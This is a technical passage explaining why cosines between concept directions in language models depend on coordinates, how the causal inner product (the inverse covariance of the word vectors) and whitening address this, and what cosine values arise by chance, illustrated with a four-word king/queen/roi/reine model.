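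Yao and colleagues' main example is attention. An attention head computes a "query" vector for one token and a "key" vector for another, and their dot product determines how much information passes between the tokens. As with context vectors and word vectors, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves these products unchanged but can change the angle between two keys, so the model's computation does not determine that angle. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to the tokens' positions. This restricts which matrices work, but the remaining ones can still stretch some pairs of entries more than others, which changes angles.

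The KeyDiff method saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines with each other. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works, but they point out that it could discard different tokens in two versions of a model with identical outputs. They propose measuring the difference between two keys by how much swapping them would change the attention scores, averaged over the model's queries, which would give the same result in both versions.

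Whether a cosine is meaningful depends on where in the network one measures it. The same change does not affect the residual stream, the activations that pass from one layer to the next, so it gives no reason to reject cosines there.

At the output of LLaMA-2, a normalisation step limits the freedom but does not remove it. The model rescales its last activation to a fixed length and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which gives the context vector. Doubling one of these factors and halving the matching entry of every word vector leaves all the scores, and therefore the predictions, the same, but it can change angles. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but halving their second entries reduces the angle between them to about 53 degrees. Some matrices A do not correspond to another setting of LLaMA-2's weights, because they would need an extra step that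 its design lacks.

Training yields one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the angles between concept directions in those weights are facts. But each angle is a property of those weights and the procedure that produced them, and other weights that compute the same function may not share it. To draw a more general conclusion, researchers would have to show that the angle recurs across training runs and random starting points. Yao and colleagues say researchers rarely do this.

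*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) provides some related evidence from ten independently trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Picozzi gave the models the same texts and checked whether they ranked pairs of texts in the same order from most to least similar. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for similarity based on next-token probabilities, 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle of the network, and 0.61 for distances between activations in the last layer.

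The algebra alone gives no reason to expect different models' activations to agree, so Picozzi's correlations of about 0.6 suggest that training favours some arrangements over others. However, Picozzi compared distances between texts, not angles between concept directions. The models also differed in design, size and training data, so his comparison is not the test with repeated runs that Yao and colleagues ask for.

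### What training might add

Two versions of a model can make the same predictions without being equally likely to result from training. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which depends on the coordinates. The squared lengths of the four word vectors add up to 8 in the old coordinates and 12 in the new ones, while the context vector has the same length in both. A penalty on squared lengths would therefore favour the old version, which has the right angle.

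Even without a penalty, the training method may affect the angle. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. That direction depends on the choice of coordinates even if the error does not. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Yibo Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent favours concept directions that are parallel across word pairs and nearly perpendicular between unrelated concepts.

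Their mathematical model treats each token as a list of two-valued concepts. A text fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. If a text fixes the gender as female, the correct probability of "king" is zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the log odds of "queen" over "king". These log odds are the inner product of the context vector and the difference between the two word vectors, so the vectors keep growing, and what training adds to them increasingly determines their directions.

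If the context vectors stay fixed, every word pair for gender has to separate the same two contexts, one male and one female. Gradient descent then moves all the word differences toward the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin, so the differences become parallel.

If the context vectors also change, the word-side and context-side directions approach each other. Suppose u is a word difference, v is a context difference, and the error is exp(−u·v), which falls as u·v grows. A gradient step then adds a multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. If u starts at (1, 0) and v at (0, 1), a step with a multiple of 0.5 moves them to (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The angle between them drops from 90 to 37 degrees, and further steps reduce it toward zero.

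Right angles between different concepts follow from a result like the lemma in the previous section. If no chain of dependencies connects two concepts, and the model has learned the correct probabilities, the word-side direction of one is perpendicular to the context-side direction of the other. If each concept's word-side and context-side directions are the same, the two concepts' word-side directions are also perpendicular under the ordinary dot product.

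The proof about gradient descent covers only part of real training. It considers one concept at a time, replaces the softmax error with a simpler exponential one, and describes the limit of infinite training. The result that the two sides align also assumes that the vectors start perpendicular and equal in length, which is roughly true of random vectors with many entries. The wider model has exactly one token for every combination of concepts, unlike any real vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for right angles can fail in real language models.

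They also trained small models on artificial data with three to seven concepts. The average cosine was at least 0.97 among the steps on each side and between the two sides. Different concepts were nearly perpendicular even when they depended on each other in the data. The training method can therefore produce right angles between related concepts, so a right angle is a poor sign that two concepts are independent.

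Jiang and colleagues tested this match in LLaMA-2 using sentences from books in two languages. They averaged the difference between the context vectors of each sentence and its translation, then compared the result with word-side directions. The directions for matching languages were closer than those for unrelated concepts, but their cosines were well below those in the simulations. Later tests found that ordinary angles separate concepts well in LLaMA-2 but not in Gemma, so gradient descent does not reliably produce meaningful angles across models.

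A more recent theory describes the whole course of training and does not always end with parallel steps. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analyse a network that learns about objects with two concepts, shape and colour. They track the cosine between the step from circle to square among red objects and the same step among blue ones. One can split this step into a part that both colours share and a part that has opposite signs for the two colours. If ν is the squared length of the second part divided by that of the first, the cosine is

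(1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

The network's inputs have a value ν_in, and its target outputs have a value ν_out. Yang and colleagues prove that, for the simplest network, training ends with the geometric mean of the two, ν = √(ν_in ν_out). If the input steps have a cosine of 0.6 (ν_in = 0.25) and the target steps have a cosine of 0.92 (ν_out = 0.04), the learned steps end with a cosine of 0.82. The learned steps become exactly parallel only if ν_in or ν_out is zero. Yang and colleagues note that this result may not hold for next-token prediction, where the target is a single word drawn from many possible ones.

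Training may also take a very long time to reach the theory's end point. If the network's weights start small and ν_in ν_out is below 1, the cosine first rises almost to 1 and stays there before falling to its final value. This phase lasts longer when the initial weights are smaller, so training could stop while the steps are still more parallel than they would be at the end point.

Yang and colleagues solve these equations for linear networks trained on squared error, not softmax. For networks with two common kinds of nonlinear function, they prove that applying the function generally makes the steps less parallel. They found signs of this in Gemma 4, using 18 concepts, each a translation between two languages. Removing the nonlinear function from the block just before the final activations made the steps more parallel for all 18.

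This work explains how a concept comes to have one direction, but not why two concepts should be perpendicular. Yang and colleagues assume that the parts of the data encoding shape and colour are perpendicular. An intermediate cosine such as 0.82 also depends on the coordinates, since only exactly parallel steps keep the same angle under every change of coordinates.

### Measuring angles by their effect on predictions

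Predictions do determine one kind of geometry. Suppose a small vector δ is added to the context vector. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is then approximately

½ δ·Cδ.

Here C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with each word weighted by its current probability. For two changes δ and ε, the number δ·Cε is an inner product. Changing coordinates leaves this number the same because the effect on C cancels the effects on δ and ε.

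In the new coordinates of the four-word model, at the context (1, −0.5), C has the rows (1.21, 0.79) and (0.79, 0.79). Multiplying C by the context-side gender direction (1, −1) gives (0.42, 0), whose dot product with the context-side language direction (0, 1) is zero. The gender and language directions are therefore perpendicular under this rule, although they are 135 degrees apart under the ordinary dot product.

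The rule also converts probes into steering vectors. The dual steering method in the 2026 paper by Park and colleagues takes a probe and finds the δ for which Cδ is a small multiple of that probe. For the gender probe (1, 0), δ is a multiple of (1, −1), which is exactly the correct steering vector here because gender and language are independent in every context of this model.

When a model is almost certain of the next word, C is close to zero in many directions. For example, if only "father" and "uncle" have any real probability, C contains no variation in gender, and the equation for δ may have no solution. Park and colleagues solve this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to C, but this term is the ordinary dot product, so the result again depends on the coordinates. Picozzi tested a similar method in different coordinates. The steering direction stayed the same when the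 added term changed along with the coordinates, but it changed substantially when Picozzi used the identity matrix each time.

C also changes with the context. In the old coordinates, the squared length of the gender direction is 0.42 at the context (1, 0.5) but only 0.01 at (3, 0.5), where a female word is already almost certain. This geometry therefore gives no single angle between two concepts for the whole model. The causal inner product uses the same rule in every context. Park and colleagues choose that rule by requiring causally separable concepts to be perpendicular.

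## The causal inner product and how it is computed

Park and colleagues chose to require that separable concepts be perpendicular; they did not discover this property in the weights. In the talk on this work, Veitch said that the researchers put the property in by hand and that the ordinary dot product generally lacks it.

### The definition

One can write any inner product on the differences between word vectors with a matrix M:

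⟨u, v⟩ = u·Mv

M has to be symmetric, so that swapping u and v makes no difference, and positive definite, which means that every vector except zero has a positive product with itself. If M is the identity matrix I, which leaves vectors as they are, this is the ordinary dot product. The inner product is causal if

⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = 0

for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z, where γ̄_W and γ̄_Z are their word-side directions.

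The four-word model in its changed coordinates is a useful test case, because its ordinary angles are misleading:

| | Male | Female |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | king (−2, −1) | queen (0, −1) |
| French | roi (0, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The gender step is (2, 0) and the language step is (2, 2), so the angle between them is 45 degrees under the dot product. Now let M be the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the language step by M gives (0, 2), whose dot product with the gender step is zero. The two concepts are therefore perpendicular under the inner product defined by M, which makes it a causal inner product for them.

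Some models have no causal inner product. For example, if a two-dimensional model had three concepts that were all separable from each other, no choice of M could make their directions all perpendicular, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. By the same argument, if LLaMA-2 has a causal inner product, at most 4,096 concepts with word-side directions can all be separable from each other. Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, and in practice Park and colleagues look for inner products near zero.

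### From word-side to context-side directions

By the lemma about the two directions of a concept, the context-side direction λ̄_W has a positive product with γ̄_W and a product of zero with the word-side direction of every concept separable from W. If a causal inner product is known, λ̄_W can be found with one multiplication.

The unification theorem applies when W has d − 1 concepts separable from it whose word-side directions, together with γ̄_W, form a basis. In that case, Mγ̄_W points in the context-side direction of W for any causal inner product.

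To prove it, one checks that Mγ̄_W meets the conditions in the lemma. Its product with γ̄_W is

(Mγ̄_W)·γ̄_W = ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_W⟩ > 0,

because M is positive definite. For a separable concept Z,

(Mγ̄_W)·γ̄_Z = ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = 0,

by the definition of a causal inner product. The vectors perpendicular to d − 1 independent directions all lie on one line, and the positive product picks out one of its two halves. Only one direction therefore meets the conditions, and it has to be that of λ̄_W.

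In the four-word model, multiplying the gender step (2, 0) by M gives (2, −2). Adding this vector to any context vector raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by (2, −2)·(2, 0) = 4 and leaves the log odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged, because (2, −2)·(2, 2) = 0. Adding the gender step itself would raise both log odds by 4.

Mathematicians call the map from γ̄_W to Mγ̄_W a Riesz isomorphism. A context vector acts as a rule that assigns a number to each word difference. For the step from "king" to "queen", that number is the log odds of "queen" over "king". Fixing one vector in an inner product gives the same kind of rule, because the inner product then assigns a number to every choice of the other vector. The Riesz isomorphism maps each word-side vector to the rule it gives when fixed, and every linear rule comes from exactly one word-side vector.

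An inner product therefore converts word-side vectors to context-side vectors and back. The ordinary dot product leaves a vector's coordinates unchanged in this conversion, and people assume this when they steer with a probe's weights. A causal inner product converts word-side vectors by multiplying them by M, which takes each concept's word-side direction to its context-side direction.

Lee and colleagues call this unification a central theoretical contribution of their work. The measurement and intervention theorems hold without an inner product, but having one makes it possible to build a steering vector from just a list of word pairs.

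### An assumption about randomly chosen words

To use the theorem, one needs M. Park and colleagues consider it infeasible to work M out from the directions of individual concepts.

They start instead from an observation about vocabularies. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French and not English gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let γ be the word vector of a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. They assume that for separable concepts W and Z, the numbers λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ are independent. The derivation below uses only the weaker condition that these numbers are uncorrelated.

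Adding λ̄_W to a context vector changes the score of each token y by λ̄_W·γ(y). So if W is gender and Z is language, the assumption is that knowing how much a token gains from steering toward female doesn't help predict how much it gains from steering toward French.

In the four-word model, the steering vector for gender, (2, −2), changes the scores of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" by −2, 2, −2 and 2. The steering vector for language, (0, 2), changes them by −2, −2, 2 and 2. Multiplying the two changes for each word gives 4, −4, −4 and 4. These products average zero, so the two sets of changes are uncorrelated.

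Park and colleagues acknowledge that gender and language may be correlated in running text. They avoid such correlations by counting each distinct token once, so a common word such as "the" has the same weight as a rare fragment.

The assumption therefore also covers tokens for which the concepts make little sense, such as punctuation marks and pieces of code. A semicolon has no gender, but steering toward female still changes its score, and that change counts as much as the one for "queen". The intuition about French words and gender does not extend to such tokens, so the assumption needs checking in a real model. Park and colleagues later did this for one pair of concepts in LLaMA-2.

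### Deriving the formula

The derivation also requires that a causal inner product exists and that the model has d concepts W₁, …, W_d, each separable from all the others, whose word-side directions form a basis. The matrix G has these directions as its columns, each scaled to length 1 under the causal inner product. Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped.

The entry in row i and column j of GᵀMG is the causal inner product of the directions of W_i and W_j. This is 1 if i and j are the same and 0 otherwise, so

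GᵀMG = I.

Solving for M gives M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. If one knew all d directions and their lengths, the calculation could stop here.

The assumption about random words replaces that knowledge. By the unification theorem, the columns of MG are the context-side directions of the d concepts. The matrix of covariances between the score changes they cause, taken over the whole vocabulary, is GᵀM Cov(γ) MG, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. By assumption, the covariance is zero for any two different concepts. Only the variances on the diagonal remain, and they are positive. Calling this diagonal matrix D⁻¹,

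GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹.

From GᵀMG = I it follows that GᵀM is the inverse of G and that MG is the inverse of Gᵀ. Substituting both gives

Cov(γ) = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ.

If D is the identity matrix, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹. Then

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹,

and the causal inner product of two word differences u and v is

⟨u, v⟩ = u·Cov(γ)⁻¹v.

The steering vector for a concept is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W. Both formulas use only the model's table of word vectors and the word pairs for each concept.

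For the four words, the first entries (−2, 0, 0, 2) have variance 2, the second entries (−1, −1, 1, 1) have variance 1, and their covariance is 1. So the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which is the matrix M used above.

Here we can also check the result against the concept directions. The gender and language steps both have length 2 under this inner product, so the scaled directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1). G has these directions as its columns, so its rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1). GGᵀ then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the same as the covariance matrix.

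### The free scalings

The derivation does not require D to be the identity matrix. A symmetric matrix with d rows has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d directions perpendicular to each other sets d(d − 1)/2 conditions, one for each pair. That leaves d free numbers, one scale for each concept, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues write that they have no principle for choosing these scales, and they use D = I in their experiments.

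D⁻¹ contains the variances of the score changes that the scaled concept directions cause. Setting D to the identity matrix therefore treats every concept in the basis as having the same spread over the vocabulary, measured in units of that concept's length. Another choice of D would make some concepts longer and others shorter.

For the concepts in the basis, this choice affects neither the right angles nor the directions of the steering vectors. Suppose that in the four-word model M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5), which doubles the length of the language step. The gender and language steps are still perpendicular, and the steering vector for gender is still (2, −2). But the choice does affect angles for steps that change more than one concept. The step from "king" to "reine", (4, 2), changes both gender and language, and its angle with the gender step is 45 degrees under the original M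 and 63 degrees under the new one.

So even if every assumption holds, a causal cosine of, say, 0.4 between two concepts that are not separable partly reflects the choice D = I. English⇒French and French⇒German, which share a language, are one such pair. A cosine of zero between two concepts in the basis does not depend on the choice of D.

Setting D = I is practical because it removes G from the formula, leaving only the covariance matrix to compute. Most other choices would require knowing the d concept directions in order to stretch or shrink them individually.

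This convenience can make the theorem look stronger than it is. Park and colleagues point out that the theorem rules out most inner products, including the ordinary dot product if M = I fits no D, but this is true only once the concept directions are known. For any symmetric, positive definite M, there is a matrix G for which GᵀMG is the identity matrix and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G is diagonal. For the dot product, the columns of G are the principal axes of the word vectors, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors are uncorrelated. If the model's concepts lay along those axes, the dot product would be causal too. They do not in the four-word model, where the longer axis is about 32 degrees from the gender direction.

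We therefore cannot tell from the covariance matrix alone whether its inverse is the right M, or which directions represent concepts. Even with D = I, many sets of d perpendicular directions satisfy GGᵀ = Cov(γ), and the equation doesn't determine which of them, if any, consists of concepts people would recognise.

### Where 4,096 separable concepts would come from

The condition that a model has d mutually separable concepts is easy to meet in two dimensions but hard to check in 4,096. Many familiar concepts are not separable from each other. Verb tense and noun number, for example, apply to different kinds of words. "Cows" has a number but no past tense, so the two concepts cannot vary independently in the same word.

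The theorem requires separability only between two concepts at a time. This is a much weaker condition than requiring a separate token for every combination of concepts, which would be impossible because just fifteen two-valued concepts have 32,768 combinations and LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens. But the theorem still requires thousands of concepts that each have a consistent direction. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, ten of which concern verbs.

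The derivation requires the 4,096 concepts to exist, but nobody has to list them to compute Cov(γ)⁻¹. The derivation therefore motivates the formula more than it guarantees that the formula works in a particular model. The formula might work reasonably well for the concepts people care about even if the full set does not exist.

### A lopsided vocabulary

If the four-word model had no token for "reine" and had to build the word from two pieces, as LLaMA-2 does with "princess", its vocabulary would consist of "king", "queen" and "roi". Gender and language would still be separable, because French speakers would still have the word "reine". But the assumption about random words would fail, because a randomly chosen token that was French would always be male.

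The average of the three word vectors is (−2/3, −1/3). Both entries now have a variance of 8/9, and their covariance is 4/9. The inverse of the covariance matrix has the rows (1.5, −0.75) and (−0.75, 1.5). Under this rule, the inner product of the gender and language steps is 3, and the inner product of each step with itself is 6. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 3/6 = 0.5, which gives an angle of 60 degrees.

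The word vectors of the three remaining tokens and the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "king" to "roi" have not changed. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) would still make these steps perpendicular. So a causal inner product still exists, but the covariance formula no longer gives it.

This makes steering less accurate too. The formula now gives (3, −1.5) as the steering vector for gender. Adding it raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 6 and those of "roi" over "king" by 3, so the unwanted change in language is half as large as the intended change in gender. The two changes would be equal if the gender step itself were the steering vector, so the formula is still an improvement here, even though its assumption fails badly.

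A real vocabulary would not lose a quarter of its words in this way, but it can be uneven. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually give common strings their own tokens and split rarer ones. If a language's texts mention kings more than queens, "king" is more likely than "queen" to get its own token. Correlations in text can therefore affect which tokens are in the vocabulary, even though the formula counts each token only once.

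### Whitening

Whitening is another way to describe the same inner product. *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) defines whitening as a linear transformation that makes the covariance matrix the identity matrix, so each entry of the transformed vector has a variance of 1 and no two entries are correlated.

Let V be a whitening matrix for the word vectors, so that V Cov(γ) Vᵀ = I. Solving for the covariance matrix and inverting it gives Cov(γ)⁻¹ = VᵀV. The ordinary dot product of two whitened word differences is then

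(Vu)·(Vv) = u·VᵀVv = u·Cov(γ)⁻¹v,

which is their causal inner product before whitening. Researchers can therefore whiten the word vectors once and use ordinary lengths, angles and projections from then on.

For the four words, one whitening matrix subtracts the second entry from the first, so that (a, b) becomes (a − b, b). It turns the gender step into (2, 0) and the language step into (0, 2). This undoes the earlier change of coordinates, so the words form a square again.

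A whitening matrix is not unique, because rotating or reflecting whitened vectors does not change their covariance matrix. Park and colleagues use a square root of Cov(γ)⁻¹. For the four words, the symmetric square root turns the gender step into about (1.79, −0.89) and the language step into about (0.89, 1.79). These numbers differ from those above, but both steps still have length 2 and are perpendicular. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) notes that, in general, these whitened versions have the same inner products, so any method that relies on cosines gives the same results with all of them.

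To keep the model's predictions the same, one has to multiply the context vectors by the inverse transpose of V. A concept's word-side and context-side directions then differ only in length. If the assumptions behind the formula hold, one can safely steer with the word-side direction in these coordinates, because adding it to a context vector no longer mixes two different kinds of quantity.

Whitening can change a space a lot. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports an experiment on a dataset called Digits in which the variances of a network's activations along their principal axes ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. Whitening made them all about 1, stretching the narrowest direction about eightfold and shrinking the widest to about a sixth of its length. The experiment used activations rather than word vectors, but whitening has the same kind of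 effect on both. Differences that are tiny before whitening can dominate afterwards, and so can errors in estimating them.

### Why changes of coordinates no longer matter

The ordinary angle between two concepts changes when someone multiplies all word vectors by an invertible matrix A, although the predictions stay the same. The causal angle does not change. The covariance matrix becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, so its inverse becomes A⁻ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ A⁻¹, and the product of the new steps Au and Av is

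(Au)·A⁻ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ A⁻¹(Av) = u·Cov(γ)⁻¹v.

Adding a fixed vector β to every word vector makes no difference either, because computing a covariance involves subtracting the average first.

One of the earlier changes of coordinates added ten times the second entry to the first and brought the gender and language steps within 6 degrees of each other. The covariance matrix of the four words then has rows (101, 10) and (10, 1), and the two steps are still perpendicular under the inner product defined by its inverse.

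Under the conditions of the theorem by Marconato and colleagues, two models that make identical predictions must also have identical causal cosines. This answers the objection that cosines depend on an arbitrary description of the model.

Inverting a covariance matrix with any fixed weights on the tokens gives cosines that stay the same under every change of coordinates, so this invariance does not show that the causal cosine is the right quantity to measure. For example, one could weight each token by its frequency in English newspapers. The three-word vocabulary amounts to giving "reine" a weight of zero, and its misleading cosine of 0.5 is just as stable. The equal weights in the causal inner product come from the assumption about random words.

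The causal inner product is closely related to the geometry that Park and colleagues adopted in 2026. The later geometry uses a matrix C, which is also a covariance matrix of the word vectors but weights each token by its probability in the current context. If the context vector is zero, all tokens have the same score and therefore the same probability, so C equals Cov(γ). The causal inner product is thus the later geometry at this one point. Real contexts usually make a few tokens much more likely than the rest, so the two geometries can differ considerably.

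In the four-word model, they still agree about the direction to steer in, since both give a multiple of (1, −1) for gender.

The connection also gives meaning to the length of a steering vector. Nguyen and Leng use the causal geometry to compare context vectors, and show that the squared length of a difference δ between two of them is δ·Cov(γ)δ. This is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the score changes that δ causes. The vector (2, −2) raises or lowers each of the four scores by 2, so its causal length is 2. The vector (2, 0) has the same ordinary length as (0, 2), but it changes the scores by −4, 0, 0 and 4, so its causal length is about 2.8.

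### Computing it for a real model

For LLaMA-2, M can be computed without running the model on any text. The calculation starts with a table of 32,000 rows, one for each token, and 4,096 columns. Subtracting the average row from every row, multiplying the transpose of the resulting table by the table itself, and dividing by 32,000 gives the covariance matrix. The inverse of this matrix is M.

Park and colleagues estimate a concept's direction by averaging the differences within its word pairs and dividing the result by its length under the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to 28 pairs of languages in three newer models. It treats dictionary translations as approximate counterfactual pairs, since a word and its translation seldom differ only in language.

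*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) computes the matrix without subtracting the average, and adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, called a ridge term. Both changes make the inner product depend more on the choice of coordinates.

Adding (2, 1) to all four word vectors has no effect on the predictions. It moves "king" to (0, 0), "queen" to (2, 0), "roi" to (2, 2) and "reine" to (4, 2). The true covariance matrix stays the same, but computing it without subtracting the average gives a matrix with rows (6, 3) and (3, 2). With the inverse of that matrix as the inner product, gender and language have a cosine of −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. In real models, the effect of not subtracting the average depends on how far the average word vector is from zero. Acharya and colleagues repeated their main analysis with the average subtracted and got nearly the same result.

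A ridge term is useful when the word vectors hardly vary in some directions, because the inverse would otherwise stretch those directions enormously. It is necessary if the calculation uses a subset of the vocabulary with no more tokens than the vectors have entries, since the covariance matrix then has no inverse. But the ridge term makes the result depend on the coordinates, as it does in dual steering. In the transformed coordinates, adding 0.1 times the identity matrix to the covariance matrix of the four words reduces the angle between gender and language from 90 to 85 degrees, while in the original coordinates, where the words form a square, the angle stays at 90 degrees.

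### What "causal" refers to

The word "causal" in the name refers to which properties of the outputs can vary independently of each other, and the method does not uncover causes inside the network. A person can judge from the words alone, without looking at a model, whether two concepts can vary in this way. The covariance matrix describes how a table of stored vectors is spread out. It contains no information about causes, and computing it involves no experiment on the network.

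The term "causally separable" comes from *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, where it has a stricter meaning. That paper calls two concepts separable only if the image can be composed from a part that depends on the first concept, a part that depends on the second, and whatever else is in the image. Species and sex are not separable in pictures of deer and humans. Male deer usually have antlers and men do not, so no part of the image shows sex independently of species. The paper's method failed to edit one of these concepts separately from the other.

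Species and sex would count as causally separable under the definition that Park and colleagues use for words, because "man", "woman", "stag" and "doe" cover all four combinations. But if the step from "stag" to "doe" is not parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", sex has no single word-side direction for both species, and changing the inner product cannot make the two steps parallel.

Separable concepts are therefore perpendicular under a causal inner product by definition. The inverse covariance matrix provides such an inner product if we assume exact word-side directions, enough separable concepts, no correlation between those concepts over the vocabulary, and the chosen scales. Experiments are needed to determine whether the formula makes particular concepts perpendicular in a trained model, since the three-word vocabulary shows that it can fail to.

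Finding cosines near zero is not enough in such experiments. Lee and colleagues and Marinov and colleagues both note that in a space with thousands of dimensions, whitening can make unrelated or even random directions nearly perpendicular. A more informative test also checks whether concepts that are not separable have clearly larger cosines, and whether the steering vectors from the formula change one concept without changing the others.

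## Concepts as unit vectors on a sphere

A concept's word-side direction has a sign but no fixed length, so Park and colleagues scale it to length 1 under the causal inner product. Each concept direction is then a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the direction of the reverse concept is the opposite point.

Some directional data have no meaningful sign. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, contrasts a compass heading, which changes when reversed, with a straight fibre in a brain scan, which has an axis but no direction because it runs along the same line from either end. Some methods of finding concepts also return only an axis, so someone has to choose the sign afterwards.

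### An ellipsoid in the original coordinates

A vector u has length 1 under the causal inner product if

u·Cov(γ)⁻¹u = 1.

In the changed coordinates of the four-word model, Cov(γ)⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). For u = (a, b) the condition becomes

a² − 2ab + 2b² = 1,

which is the equation of a tilted ellipse. The points for gender, (1, 0), and language, (1, 1), both lie on it, although their ordinary lengths are 1 and 1.41. With more than two dimensions, the same condition gives an ellipsoid.

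The ellipsoid's axes lie along the principal axes of the word vectors. Each semi-axis is as long as the standard deviation of the word vectors in that direction, here 1.62 and 0.62. A step therefore has to be longer to reach the surface in directions where the word vectors are more spread out. Whitening turns the ellipsoid into a sphere.

Steering vectors have their own ellipsoid, δ·Cov(γ)δ = 1, which is long in the directions where the first is short. The steering vector for gender, (1, −1), lies on it. Since δ·Cov(γ)δ is the variance across the vocabulary of the score changes that δ causes, the changes caused by any steering vector on this ellipsoid have a standard deviation of 1. Equal multiples of two such vectors therefore cause score changes with the same standard deviation.

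Scaling a concept direction to length 1 discards the sizes of the individual steps between words. Activations can be scaled the same way, which discards their lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this on seven models, using datasets about truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Probes trained on the scaled activations were about as accurate as those trained on the original activations, while probes that used only the length stayed near chance.

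This supports methods that rotate an activation toward a concept and keep its length, such as SphericalSteer, which *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes. But length still affected text quality. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations until their cosine with the concept was 0.7, making the activations 20% longer improved perplexity (a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the target concept.

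### What cosines to expect by chance

Whether a cosine is large depends on the cosines that unrelated directions typically have. An unrelated direction can be modeled as a unit vector x drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. Rotating the coordinates does not change angles, so the fixed direction it is compared with can be taken to be (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine between them is then x₁, the first entry of x.

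The values x₁ and −x₁ are equally likely, so the average cosine is 0. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of x₁² is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.022 in 2,048 and 0.016 in 4,096.

Two random directions in the four-word model would form a right angle only by coincidence, but in LLaMA-2, where d = 4,096, they should be nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in LLaMA-2 has an average absolute value of 0.012 and lies between −0.031 and 0.031 about 95% of the time. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations from zero, even though it corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees.

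The calculation assumes that the random directions are evenly spread. If the vectors have variances s₁, …, s_d along their principal axes, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

√(s₁² + … + s_d²) / (s₁ + … + s_d).

If 410 of 4,096 directions have a variance of 10 and the others have a variance of 1, the cosine similarity between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.027, as it would for evenly spread vectors in about 1,360 dimensions. The causal inner product whitens the word vectors, which makes their variance equal in all directions, so 1/√d is a better estimate of the standard deviation under the causal inner product than under the ordinary one.

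Steps that share a word need a different baseline. Let a, b and c be the vectors of three unrelated words, perpendicular to each other and all of length r. For the steps from a to b and from a to c,

(b − a)·(c − a) = b·c − b·a − a·c + a·a = r².

Each step has length √2 r, so the cosine is r²/2r² = 0.5. If the second step starts where the first ends, then

(b − a)·(c − b) = −b·b = −r²,

and the cosine is −0.5. Geometrically, the three words are equally far apart and form a triangle with angles of 60 degrees. A cosine of 0.5 between such steps is therefore no evidence of related meanings.

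The cosine between the steps from the shared word depends on the vectors' lengths. It is 0.8 if the shared word's vector is twice as long as the other two, and 0.2 if it is half as long.

The effect remains after averaging. Suppose French⇒German and French⇒Spanish each have n word pairs, and m of the French words appear in both lists. If all the words were unrelated, the dot product of the two average steps would be mr²/n² and each average step would have a squared length of 2r²/n, so the cosine would be m/(2n). The cosine would be 0.5 if the French lists were identical, even if every translation were replaced with a random token, and 0.25 if the lists had half their French words in common.

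### Estimating a direction from noisy pairs

Since real word pairs are only roughly parallel, Park and colleagues average the steps of all n pairs,

γ̃_W = (1/n) Σ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))],

and divide the result by its causal length, √⟨γ̃_W, γ̃_W⟩. This is the normalised mean difference.

A simple model gives an idea of its accuracy. Suppose every step has length 1 and a cosine of c with the true direction, and that what remains of each step points in a random direction. The parts along the true direction add up. The remainders are nearly perpendicular to each other, so averaging shrinks them to a length of about √((1 − c²)/n). The cosine between the estimate and the true direction is then

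c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/n).

For c = 0.3, this is 0.53 with the 4 pairs for pronoun⇒possessive, 0.72 with the 11 pairs for male⇒female, and 0.93 with the 63 pairs for singular⇒plural.

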